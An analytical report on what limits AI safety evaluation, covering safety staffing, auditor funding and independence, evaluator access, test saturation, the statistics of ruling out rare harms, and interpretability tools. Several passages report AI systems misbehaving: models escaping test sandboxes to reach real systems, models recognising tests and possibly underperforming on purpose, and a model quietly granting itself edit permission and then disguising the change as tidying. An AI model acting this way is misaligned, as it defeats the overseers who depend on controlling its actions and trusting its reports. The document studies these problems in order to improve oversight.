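The 737 MAX doesn't fit this division neatly. The law required approval, but the FAA was short of staff and so delegated most of the checks, and the weakness of those checks contributed to two crashes. For Premise 4 to hold, therefore, the law must require approval, and the regulator must also be willing to let work wait and keep the standard of its checks from falling as the queue grows. The AEC's conditional permit of 1956 also supports this conclusion.

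Five technologies are too few to establish a general rule, and nearly all the evidence comes from one country. The technologies also differ in ways other than their approval laws. Governments tend to regulate a technology after people have died, or when they expect an accident to be terrible, so a simple comparison between regulated and unregulated technologies can be misleading. A better study would compare countries that regulated the same technology differently.

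The drug fees are the strongest evidence here that testing capacity affects speed, because the FDA was reviewing the same kind of product before and after the law. But the new staff and the new deadlines came at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. The reactor evidence is weaker because the designs were becoming larger and more complicated as the caseload grew.

A ten-month delay is short compared with the time it takes to develop a drug, and a six-month delay was short compared with the time it took to build a reactor. But leading AI companies now release new frontier models every few months, so a delay of either length could cover more than one generation of models.

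## Safety researchers, red-team staff and the people who train them

The FDA hired about a thousand more reviewers once drug companies were paying for them. Some AI safety organisations also have far more money than they did two years ago, so whether premise 3 holds for people depends on how many suitable candidates there are and how quickly the field can train more.

### Counting safety staff

For a column in March 2026, a Bloomberg writer asked four leading laboratories how many of their staff worked on safety. They wouldn't say, so the writer turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm. According to Mint, which republished the column, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3.4% of the four companies' combined staff of more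 than 11,000.

The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included fellows on temporary contracts and people paid rewards for finding bugs, and it used a broad definition of safety that covered security and users' mental health. But it would have missed anyone whose public profile doesn't mention safety. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the true number, because people in all its main teams work on safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also called the estimates too low, but none of the three gave a better figure. Even if Glass.ai found only half the people it was looking for, the share would be under 7%.

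A small share doesn't prove a shortage. At Google DeepMind, a company of about 4,000 people, a core team of about a dozen did most of the Nobel-winning work on protein folding. Premise 3 is about whether the number is growing fast enough, and a single count can't show that.

The data are worse for the field as a whole, which includes nonprofits, universities and governments. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring, found no high-quality estimate newer than one from 2023.

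### Many beginners, few supervisors

Most new researchers enter the field through fellowships, short programmes where they work on a project under someone more experienced. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. MATS, one of the most prestigious programmes, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. At that rate, the 2026 fellows would add at least 1,600 people, more than four times the number Glass.ai found at the four laboratories. The true figure is probably lower, since other programmes may place fewer of their fellows.

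Many fellowships accept less than 3% of applicants, so one with 50 places gets more than 1,600 applications. The same person may apply to several programmes, so there are probably fewer applicants than applications. Even so, a lack of people who want to do the work clearly doesn't limit the field.

Some of the rejected applicants are probably very good, because even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well. If scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true ability, a programme that took the top-scoring 3% would admit only about a fifth of the applicants whose ability was in the top 3%.

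The bigger problem seems to come after a fellowship. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior researchers able to supervise others. Each can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Organisations therefore look for people who need hardly any supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

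These interviews record informed opinion rather than measurements. MATS didn't formally check how well its similar report from 2024 had held up. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* draws heavily on MATS, so the two aren't independent evidence. MATS also found that some large organisations had room for more people but couldn't get their own management to approve the posts, so an extra supervisor would not have helped them.

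A long queue of applicants alongside unfilled senior posts suggests that one more applicant would add almost nothing to safety work. It is weaker evidence that one more supervisor would add a lot, because the same queue would form if employers set their standards too high or if most applicants were unsuitable. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which fits either explanation. A funder could test this by paying for an extra supervisor at several organisations and seeing whether those organisations then hired people they would otherwise have rejected.

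### Why supervisors take years to produce

The field can add supervisors only as fast as people gain experience. Suppose it has 100 supervisors, each of whom can train four juniors at a time, and a junior needs a year of close supervision before working independently. These numbers are invented to illustrate what happens over three years.

| What happens to the mentors | Trained in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
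|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their number stays at 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Ten leave at the end of each year | 400 | 360 | 320 | 1,080 |
| A quarter of the first year's trainees become mentors in year 3 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |

Ten thousand extra applicants would not change these totals. More money would change them only if it brought in mentors from elsewhere, kept current mentors from leaving or let them spend more time teaching. The third row depends on people becoming good mentors after one year of independent work, which may be optimistic. If they need three years, the total stays at 1,200, however talented they are.

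The same 100 mentors could instead train 1,600 fellows a year by running four three-month fellowships. A field can therefore have thousands of new fellows and still lack experienced researchers. Some of the employers MATS interviewed said three months was often too short to tell whether a fellow could work independently or had just done well under close supervision.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager can be an average researcher, so some people now doing research might contribute more by managing it. MATS's interviewees expected AI tools to reduce demand for junior technical work within two to five years, which could leave fewer people to promote later.

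### Managers, and where employers look for them

Research needs people to run budgets, recruit staff and decide which projects to fund. The review estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants for AI safety, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some say they miss good opportunities because they don't have time to consider them. Senior operations staff also seem scarce. An organisation that can't find someone to run its operations may be unable to take on several researchers it could otherwise hire.

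This shortage may be easier to fix than the lack of senior researchers. Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year, and the technical safety team at Coefficient Giving, the field's dominant philanthropic funder, tripled. Finance and legal staff can usually come from outside the field.

Employers want other managers to know AI safety well and share its aims, which rules out most experienced candidates. One reader of the review objected to its claim that almost nobody outside the AI safety community had experience building a field. Environmental, labour and health movements have employed people to do this for decades. If those people could learn enough about AI in a few months, part of the shortage would be due to employers not recruiting them.

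### Biology, security and languages

Red teaming needs subject experts as well as AI researchers, because someone has to judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, or whether its attack on a network is new. There seems to be no public count of red-team staff by skill, so the evidence on which skills are rarest is indirect.

The evidence of a shortage is strongest for security skills. Experts in a 2023 survey often named information security among the skills the field needed most. In a more recent analysis of the job board run by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, nearly half of the posts at AI laboratories required it. Very few training programmes teach it with AI safety in mind. However, the laboratory posts include jobs protecting a company's own systems. Models can also now find software flaws themselves, which may change which security skills are worth having.

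For biology and medicine, the closest evidence comes from the market for people who help train models. Mercor supplies AI laboratories with experts who write hard questions and correct the answers. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports that Mercor's network has more than 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and scientists, but that its chief executive puts demand at three to four times what it can supply. The chief executive has an interest in describing demand as high. Mercor offers doctors $110 to $250 an hour, while the average AI trainer earns $31. Training a model to answer medical questions isn't red teaming, but a laboratory that wants a virologist to test its safeguards has to compete with others that want the same person to improve their models.

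The work is also getting harder, so a biologist who could write a useful test last year may not be able to write one now. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who writes problems for another such company, described coming up with some that he was sure no model would solve for another two years, then watching the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour.

Language skills alone are probably less scarce. One company promised Swedish speakers at least €26 an hour to label data, but some workers reported pay as low as €3. Native speakers who can also devise attacks on a model's safeguards may be much harder to find, and data labellers' pay is weak evidence of how many there are.

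### An evaluator with money and too few staff

METR shows the difference between a shortage of money and a shortage of people. METR's *Updates* reports around $71 million in new funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. CNBC (2026) reports that METR received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

The two figures aren't quite comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from one funding initiative, more than all the contributions METR recorded that year. Still, $71 million would pay 35 people at the top of METR's advertised salary range for about four years, ignoring other costs.

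METR had about 35 staff when its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in July that she ideally wanted the team to be many times larger. She said METR could raise the money but couldn't find the people, even at salaries of up to $503,000. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions the team could study, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview.

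METR's advertised pay has risen, as one would expect if staff were the limiting resource. In 2024 METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. By December 2025 the range in its advert *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* was $250,000 to $450,000, with a $21,000 bonus for referring someone. The maximum in *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) was 38% above the 2024 maximum, and that advert had been open for 77 days by June. The job titles differ, so some of the increase may reflect more senior posts. Another advert from about the same time, *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, had the same range as the December one, but METR said it would consider much higher pay for exceptional researchers. In that advert METR sought managers who could judge other people's research on a range of problems, the kind of supervisor MATS's interviewees found scarce.

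Yet METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes strong interest from candidates and several hires, including researchers from top PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. METR had about 30 people in April, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and still fewer than 50 in October. It could recruit good people, but much more slowly than Barnes wanted.

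METR is limited by "talent, not money" only at the salaries it is willing to pay. Its president, Chris Painter, said that its pay was close to what AI companies offer but didn't include shares. Someone who left a company whose shares are rising quickly could therefore lose most of their income. METR might attract more of these people by offering several million dollars a year, but then its budget would be the limit. Painter thought clear regulation would also bring in more company staff, which suggests that some of them care whether the work will have any effect.

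AI companies also recruit independent experts in other subjects. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) cites examples including Chad Jones, the economist behind the weak-links argument, who left academia along with two colleagues for posts at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the typical salary of an American professor in economics, philosophy or political science. When an independent evaluator joins an AI company, the number of people working on safety stays the same, but fewer of them are independent.

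### How many auditors new laws would need

Legislators are about to increase demand for independent evaluators. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires outside audits of whether companies keep their own safety promises. A bill in Massachusetts would add independent evaluations of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the right skills to staff such a system, and that training more may take longer than many expect.

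According to thezvi, OpenAI's November agreements cover four outside assessors, each with its own focus. Apollo's team has six people. If five developers each needed four teams of that size all year, they would need roughly 120 evaluators in total. That is a small fraction of the year's fellows but more than twice METR's staff, and most of the 20 teams would need an experienced leader.

The six METR staff Anthropic agreed to let work inside the company may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He compared them with the much larger teams of examiners inside big banks, and expected METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

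Commercial evaluators can grow faster. Vals AI, which tests how well models do industry-specific work, grew from 8 to about 30 employees in 2026 and raised $40 million. Anthropic has hired Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test its safeguards. Large firms like Accenture already have managers and recruiters, but their staff may need time to learn the technical work. In *Where will AI assurance skills come from*, by the accountants' professional body ICAEW, an EY specialist thought that anyone checking an AI system should have helped to build one.

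Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and a colleague were drafting a federal bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until there were enough independent organisations. That would give more of these organisations time to form, but government bodies would recruit from the same small group, and some of their posts require citizenship or a security clearance.

### Who should pay the evaluators

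METR is funded by donations. It accepts access and computing credits from AI companies, but no money from frontier developers or their employees, and it wasn't paid for investigating OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and justifies this by the urgency of the work, but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

Critics worry that evaluators paid by a developer will go easy on it. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might start "rubber-stamping stuff" to keep their customers. Fathom wants governments to license evaluators. Donations avoid this conflict, but donors can lose interest. METR also still depends partly on the companies it tests, because they give it free computing credits.

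Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a shared fund of over $10 million from leading developers and philanthropists, which received more than 100 proposals in one round. Paying $500,000 each to the 120 evaluators in the calculation above would cost $60 million a year, or about 0.6% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter.

The companies could easily afford that, so the harder problem is who chooses the evaluators. Drug companies pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, but they can't choose a more lenient reviewer. An AI company that hires its own evaluator can replace it the next year. If AI companies had to pay a fee and somebody else assigned the evaluators, a company couldn't drop a strict one, and the evaluators wouldn't have to rely on donors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are instead planning their own safety standards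 body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). If that body also chose and paid the evaluators, the evaluators would still depend on the companies they were testing.

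## Testing capacity: time, access and what a test can show

An evaluator with plenty of staff and money still needs time with the model before its release, enough access to examine it properly, a safe place to run dangerous tests, and tests hard enough to distinguish between models. More computing power helps with all four, but usually only a little.

### Days before a release

In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, five business days with Astra. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and then got only four days, according to NPR. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

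More chips can't speed up much of the work of testing. METR's best-known measurement involves about 1,000 runs, in which a model attempts software tasks of different lengths. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the runs could finish in about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to get the connection to the model working, adjust the software that gives the model its tools, restart runs that break, and check suspicious successes for cheating. If the runs took no time, METR would save about a day, plus whatever time the restarts had added.

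Tests with human participants take longer still. To find out how much a model helps people do harm, researchers compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, point out that these trials can take months, while frontier models advance from week to week. They suggest using the results of past trials to predict a new model's effect from its scores on quicker tests, and keeping human trials for spot checks. The predictions would probably be least reliable where people most want them, for models very different from their predecessors.

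Testing could also start earlier. Apollo wants outsiders to examine models during training, because a model might begin to scheme partway through and learn to hide it by the final version. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo expects these assessments to run alongside training without delaying the release. But evaluators would need access to unfinished models and, ideally, the training data.

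### What the evaluator may see

A test's result can depend on which version of a model the evaluator receives. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test in which the model is asked to design genetic sequences that get past the screening DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version OpenAI planned to release refused to try. OpenAI also provided a version without trained refusals, which evaded one commercial screening program in the large majority of attempts. The method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. With only the public version, SecureBio would not have learned what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals.

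In April, SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its trained refusals still in place. The model refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio (2026) found it hard to draw conclusions from the rest. Running those tasks a thousand times more often would mainly have produced more refusals.

Some questions require access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission examine models through an ordinary connection and "further appropriate technical means". Under draft rules from April 2026, these means include access to the weights, the computers that run the model, and any access the developer gives its own employees, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute argues that testing only through a connection misses some serious risks.

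A developer can also limit which questions an evaluator investigates. When METR examined the Hugging Face break-in, its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the models' behaviour had arisen during training. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts, but they couldn't trace the behaviour to its cause.

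### An audit in which neither side shows its secrets

Developers have reason to restrict access, since anyone who copied the weights could run the model without permission. Evaluators also have reason to keep their test questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, it can train the next model on them, perhaps by accident, and the scores become much less informative.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded in January 2026, tried to solve both problems in an audit of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite that summer. Google's encrypted model and AVERI's encrypted questions went into a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Google and AVERI first had to approve the code that would run there, and the hardware then produced evidence that it was running only that code. Only AVERI could decrypt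 and grade the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions, according to *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* by OpenMined, which made the software.

The audit showed that the method can work, but it still required some trust in Google. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the evidence from the hardware. Flash-Lite is also a small model that fits on one chip, whereas a frontier model needs many. The public learned nothing about Flash-Lite's safety, because AVERI gave its findings only to Google.

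Encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, according to MINT Research. The main expense was negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. Later audits may be able to reuse some of that work, but extra chips would hardly have helped this audit.

The enclave also solves only part of the access problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), the framework on which AVERI bases its work, argues that a credible audit needs deep access to information the company doesn't publish. AVERI got secret questions and their answers, but it would need more to check how Google trained the model or responded to warning signs.

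### Safe places to run dangerous tests

To test whether a model can hack, an evaluator needs computers for it to attack and a reliable barrier between them and the internet. Several of these barriers failed in 2026. According to a column in SC Media, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs that summer and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems from third-party evaluators' test environments. OpenAI reported a similar failure at Irregular, a company that runs such tests. The model had been told it had no internet access, but it did, and the name of its fictional target happened to match a real website.

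Failures were rare, with three cases in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. But a single failure can harm an organisation that never agreed to take part. Of the affected organisations Anthropic could reach, two hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

Irregular traced the incidents its customers disclosed to one faulty scenario, so they weren't independent failures. The disclosures show that more than one leading developer relied on Irregular's test environment. That suggests secure test sites are scarce, although the developers may just have preferred Irregular. The Hugging Face break-in had a different cause. OpenAI's models escaped from OpenAI's own test environment through a previously unknown flaw.

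OpenAI's next step is better evidence of scarcity. OpenAI later explained that it had paused some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation, network controls and monitoring. During that pause, secure infrastructure limited that training, and more chips of the same kind would not have allowed it to continue.

Compute can help with monitoring. METR has built a program that checks each action a model attempts and blocks dangerous ones, and METR's *Notes* describe the remaining gaps in the evidence that it works. But using more chips to run more copies of a badly configured environment just gives a model more chances to escape.

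### Tests that models outgrow

Evaluators call a test saturated when it can no longer track progress, as happened to Anthropic's hacking benchmarks with Opus 4.6. METR has the same problem measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete half the time. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

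METR makes these estimates by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures. The curve shows the limit of the model's ability only if the model fails some of the longest tasks. If it solves nearly everything, the data are consistent with a horizon slightly above the longest tasks or one several times higher. METR runs each task six times. Running each one sixty times would measure the model's success rate on those tasks more precisely, but it wouldn't show how the model does on harder ones.

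Adding harder tasks to a test takes human work. METR usually pays skilled people to do each task to measure how long it takes. If two people each attempted 50 new tasks of 32 hours, they would need 3,200 hours, more than a year and a half of full-time work for one person. Testing for higher reliability would be harder. METR (2026) estimates that measuring the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of lengths, with fewer than 1% of them faulty.

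Security tests can also require buying flaws that nobody has published. A customer asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder version of a popular hacking test using serious flaws of this kind. Its chief executive told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. At those prices, 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but a small evaluator might not be able to.

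A test can also stop being useful as a warning before models reach the top score. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on SecureBio's virology test, higher than any human expert who took it. A score below the experts' might once have reassured people, but no future frontier model is likely to get one. SecureBio can still use the test to compare how much virology models know, but the scores alone don't show how much more dangerous the better model is.

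Since May, METR has written in a headline on its front page that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and "getting harder to measure". As a result, developers have relied more on judgement. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 couldn't replace an entry-level researcher rested partly on a survey of 16 of its own researchers, because the model had become too capable for the existing tests.

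Another response is to assume that a model has a dangerous ability unless tests rule it out. After testing Astra, OpenAI said in August that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities, so it expanded testing and tightened security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A developer that does this doesn't need such precise tests, but it may pay for safeguards the model doesn't need.

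### Tests that models recognise

Other models besides Opus 4.6 can recognise a test. In November 2026, METR researchers used AI agents to examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A model that can do this could behave well in alignment tests and differently everywhere else.

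There is some direct evidence that models respond to such clues. In 2025, METR planted false labels in some of GPT-5's tasks. According to a passage quoted by Ivanov, the model refused more often when the task was labelled as a test of dangerous hacking or refusal was labelled as the desired result. It rarely mentioned the label in its final answer, so someone reading only the answers would probably have missed the reason for the refusals.

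Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, has argued that alignment assessments are less reliable than developers say. Models can probably tell when they are being tested, and they could deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI acknowledges that test awareness limits what its own alignment results for Astra can show. But Alex Mallen, a Redwood researcher, told NPR there was "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. A model that recognises a test may therefore just be doing what it thinks the testers want, which still distorts the result but is much less worrying than cheating to achieve a long-term goal.

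Evaluators can make tests more realistic by basing them on real work, as OpenAI did when it simulated its staff's coding tasks. Developers have a great deal of this material, but outside evaluators have little access to it, which is part of why realistic tests are scarce.

### Three million clean trials

Even a perfectly realistic test has trouble ruling out rare harms. Suppose a model does something harmful with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no harm in n trials is

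(1 − p)^n

To find the 95% upper bound on the harm rate, one looks for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives, for small p,

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. No harm in 300 trials shows that the rate is probably below 1%. To show that it is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million clean trials. If one of them turns up a harmful answer, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million.

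Even if only one in a million answers were harmful, a service that handles a billion daily requests would produce a thousand harmful answers a day.

More compute clearly helps here. At an assumed cost of one cent per trial, three million short questions would cost $30,000. If each trial were a long task costing $5, the total would be $15 million. Somebody also has to judge the answers. At one minute each, three million answers would take 50,000 hours to read, or about 25 years of full-time work, so testers need a program to do most of it. If the program catches only half of the harmful answers, they need six million trials to establish the same bound.

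The trials also have to be independent, and testers often produce large numbers of questions by rewording a smaller set. If a model answers one version safely, it will probably answer the others safely too. For families of m similar questions, with a correlation of ρ between answers in the same family, the effective number of trials is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 families and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number of trials cannot exceed about 10,000, even if a program writes a million versions of each question. To get three million effective trials, a tester would need about 300,000 different families. More computing power can produce more rewordings, but a person or a program would still have to come up with the ideas for new families.

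Test awareness further reduces the number of useful trials. If a model recognised 80% of its tests and always behaved well in those, only a fifth of the trials would be informative, and the tester would need 15 million in total. If it recognised every test, no number of trials would be enough. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour.

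### The evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model's harm rate is either p, which would be too high, or half of that, which would be acceptable. A clean result is more likely if the rate is acceptable. It multiplies the odds that the rate is too high by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

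AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a tester starts with a 50% suspicion that a model fails at a worrying rate, and that rate is 1%, a clean result on AdvBench should lower the suspicion to about 7%. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, the same result should lower it only to about 44%.

Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the most that a single result can change the odds, given a fixed budget of trials. With 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Rescoring the same answers differently doesn't raise the ceiling. Kaur concludes that for such rare harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

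That conclusion depends on how many trials testers can run. If cheaper compute allowed ten million independent trials, the threshold would fall a hundredfold, to about 1.4 in ten million. Abundant compute would therefore let tests show more, as long as the testers also had enough different questions.

Kaur also examined eight evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 questions. The table shows how many clean trials a suite needs to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%.

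| True harm rate | Clean trials needed | Suites large enough | Chance that the largest suite finds no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7 of 8 | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | None | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | None | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | None | 98% |

The suites are therefore large enough to detect common harms but far too small to detect rare ones. A model that did something catastrophic once in 10,000 trials would usually pass even the largest suite. Comparing two models is harder than putting a bound on one model's harm rate. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate needs about 3,700 questions for each model, more than any of the suites contains.

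Kaur assumed the harm rates instead of measuring them, so the audit shows what suites of these sizes could detect, not how dangerous any model is. The suites also measure different things. One mainly checks whether models refuse harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The table's figures were calculated as if the questions were independent, which makes the suites look better than they are.

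A skilled attack can provide as much evidence as thousands of ordinary questions. Suppose a red-team campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold, about as much as after 4,400 clean questions with a worrying rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure reduces the odds by only a third. The campaign's usefulness depends on how well it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones, much as the predictive validity of a drug test can matter more than the number of drugs tested.

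Kaur's percentages are illustrative. To measure the real ones, testers would have to run the same campaign on a model they knew to be dangerous and on one they knew to be acceptable. Developers often build models they know to be dangerous, but almost none report how often their attacks on those models succeed. Testers also have to count campaigns correctly. If an expert tries a hundred prompts, choosing each after seeing the previous answer, that counts as one campaign.

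### Harms nobody listed

Automated red teaming makes it easy to run large numbers of tests. In several studies, attacking programs found more weaknesses than human red-teamers, faster and at lower cost. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that these studies don't support the conclusion, drawn by some people, that companies no longer need human red-teamers, because the studies measured how well each side searched a fixed list of harms. An attacking program that stays within the list won't find a harm the designers left off, however long it runs.

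Gaikwad compares this with early work on the security of banking systems. For about twenty years, academic researchers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. A 1993 survey of fraud at cash machines found that criminals had exploited mistakes in how banks built and ran the machines, and had hardly ever broken the codes. Better mathematical attacks wouldn't have revealed those mistakes, and the researchers who later found new kinds of attack mostly came from other fields.

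Medicine has had the same problem with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. In a 2020 study, Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device missed. Gaikwad picked these cases because the tests had missed something important, so the cases don't show how often that happens.

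In his own experiment, Gaikwad gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, 75 harmful requests in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but it gave 35 unsafe answers to the 375 requests in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, or 9.3%. By the rule of three, the English result is compatible with a rate of up to 4%, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

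The experiment supports only part of the argument. Gaikwad used the same list of harms in every language, so the experiment shows that English tests miss failures in other languages, but it doesn't show that the list lacks important harms. One program translated the requests, another judged the answers, and no speaker of the languages checked the results. A frontier model might also do much better.

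The experiment took about two hours on an ordinary computer. A shortage of compute or human labour wasn't stopping anyone from running it, but somebody had to decide that those languages were worth testing before the programs could do nearly all the remaining work. People may therefore matter most for choosing where to look, while automation does the searching. Gaikwad accepts that the argument would fail if an attacking program working from an English list found harms specific to other cultures as often as people from those cultures do.

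A simple formula separates what more trials can fix from what they can't. Let w be the share of real use that is unlike anything in the test. If all n trials are clean, and they represent the rest of real use fairly, the upper bound on the overall harm rate is about

(1 − w) × 3/n + w

The last term allows for the worst case, in which every use the test misses leads to harm. More trials shrink the first term but not the last. If the test misses just 0.1% of real use, three million clean trials show only that the overall rate of harm is below about one in a thousand. The worst case is unlikely, but if even 1% of the untested uses led to harm, they would add ten harmful cases per million uses, ten times the target that the three million trials were meant to check.

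No one knows how large w is for a frontier model. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 real questions to chatbots and found the test requests roughly three times as similar to one another as to the real questions. Most people aren't trying to do harm, so one would expect a difference. A fairer comparison would use requests from real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

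Once a model is in use, reports of failures can add missing harms to the list. This seems to work to some extent. In 2023, researchers got around GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by using languages with little training data, compared with Gaikwad's 9.3%, although the models and attacks were different. But databases of AI incidents rely mostly on English-language news, so developers may take much longer to learn of a failure that mainly affects Yoruba speakers than of one that affects Americans.

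## Interpretability tools

During testing, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview added code to a file to give itself permission for an edit it wasn't allowed to make. It then hid what it had done and described this as innocent tidying, which someone who read only the model's comment might have believed. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text labelled the step a "cleanup to avoid detection".

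Behavioural tests show what a model did, while interpretability can provide evidence about why. If a model refuses to blackmail someone because it treats blackmail as wrong, it will probably also refuse in situations nobody tested. If it refuses because it has recognised a test, it may not refuse in those situations, even though the test transcript could be identical in both cases. Even a correct explanation is useful in a new situation only if the model works the same way there.

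### Tracing one answer

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and transforms that list layer by layer until it can predict the next token. These numbers are called activations. They are hard to read directly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The method in Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues' *Circuit Tracing* (2025) imitates part of the model with more readable components:

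1. Researchers train a replacement for the layers that process each token separately. It contains up to 30 million "features", of which only about a hundred are active on any one token. Many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas.
2. They run a prompt through the model and the replacement. Where the replacement's numbers are wrong, they add a correction called an error node, which nobody can interpret. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens.
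3. They calculate how strongly each feature affects later ones. The effect is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection, and a feature's total input is the sum of all the effects on it.
4. A program removes the least important features. This typically leaves a tenth of them and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but the result can still have tens of thousands of connections.
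5. Researchers label the remaining features, mainly by reading texts that activate them, and group those that do the same job.
6. They change some of these features inside the original model and check whether its answer changes as predicted.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". The researchers found a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, along with a shortcut. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku used the intermediate step of identifying the state.

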